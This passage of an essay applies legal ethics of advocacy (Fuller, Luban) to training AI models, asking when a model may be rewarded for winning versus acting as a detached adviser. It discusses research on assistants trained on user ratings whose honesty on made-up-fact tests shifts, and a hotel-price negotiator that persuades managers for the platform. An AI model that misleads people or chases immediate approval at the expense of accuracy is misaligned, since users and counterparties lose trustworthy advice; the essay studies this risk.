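These safeguards restrain advocates, but they don't determine when a model should be an advocate. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave one of the best-known defences of partisan lawyers in a 1958 report on professional responsibility, written with John Randall. Fuller argued that someone who investigates a case alone tends to settle too soon on a familiar explanation, and that opposing advocates keep the question open until the judge has heard the best case for each side. The tavern experiment gave this idea some support.

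The same report didn't extend this freedom to lawyers who advise clients. An adviser must stay detached enough to give an objective opinion. The difference makes sense, because a client usually hears no opposing argument, and no judge reviews the advice before the client acts on it.

David Luban was more critical in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). He found no good evidence that the adversary system finds the truth better than its alternatives, and two lawyers who both try to mislead a judge don't necessarily cancel each other out. Lawyers therefore can't excuse deception just by saying the system requires it. Luban made an exception for criminal defence, where partisan lawyers protect individuals against the power of the state.

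*Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (2013) also appeals to liberty, deriving lawyers' duties largely from the civil liberties in the American constitution. Protecting liberty may be a good reason to let a defence lawyer fight for a guilty client, even if doing so made verdicts less accurate. It therefore doesn't support using verdicts as a measure of truth when training a model.

Fuller's distinction still helps developers decide which models to train on decisions. Rewarding a model for winning is easier to defend when it faces an able opponent with access to the same evidence, before a judge who knows that both are partisan. A shopping assistant or a medical chatbot has no such opponent, so developers should treat it as an adviser and avoid rewarding it for a user's immediate approval.

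One model could in principle play both roles under different instructions, but separate models would be safer. A model trained to win may not follow an accuracy instruction like the one Costello and colleagues tested, and Liang and colleagues' results suggest that habits learned in one subject can carry over to others. They trained their assistants only on shopping, then tested them on other subjects. On one set of tests for made-up facts, where a higher score is better, the original model scored 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the one trained on later ratings 0.50. Immediate ratings did little harm here, but the gain from later ratings shows that what a model learns from customers can affect its honesty elsewhere.

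Fliggy's negotiator mixes the roles of advocate and adviser. It works for the platform and tries to get lower prices, but it does so by telling hotel managers what would be good for their own hotels, and nobody else is on the call to disagree.
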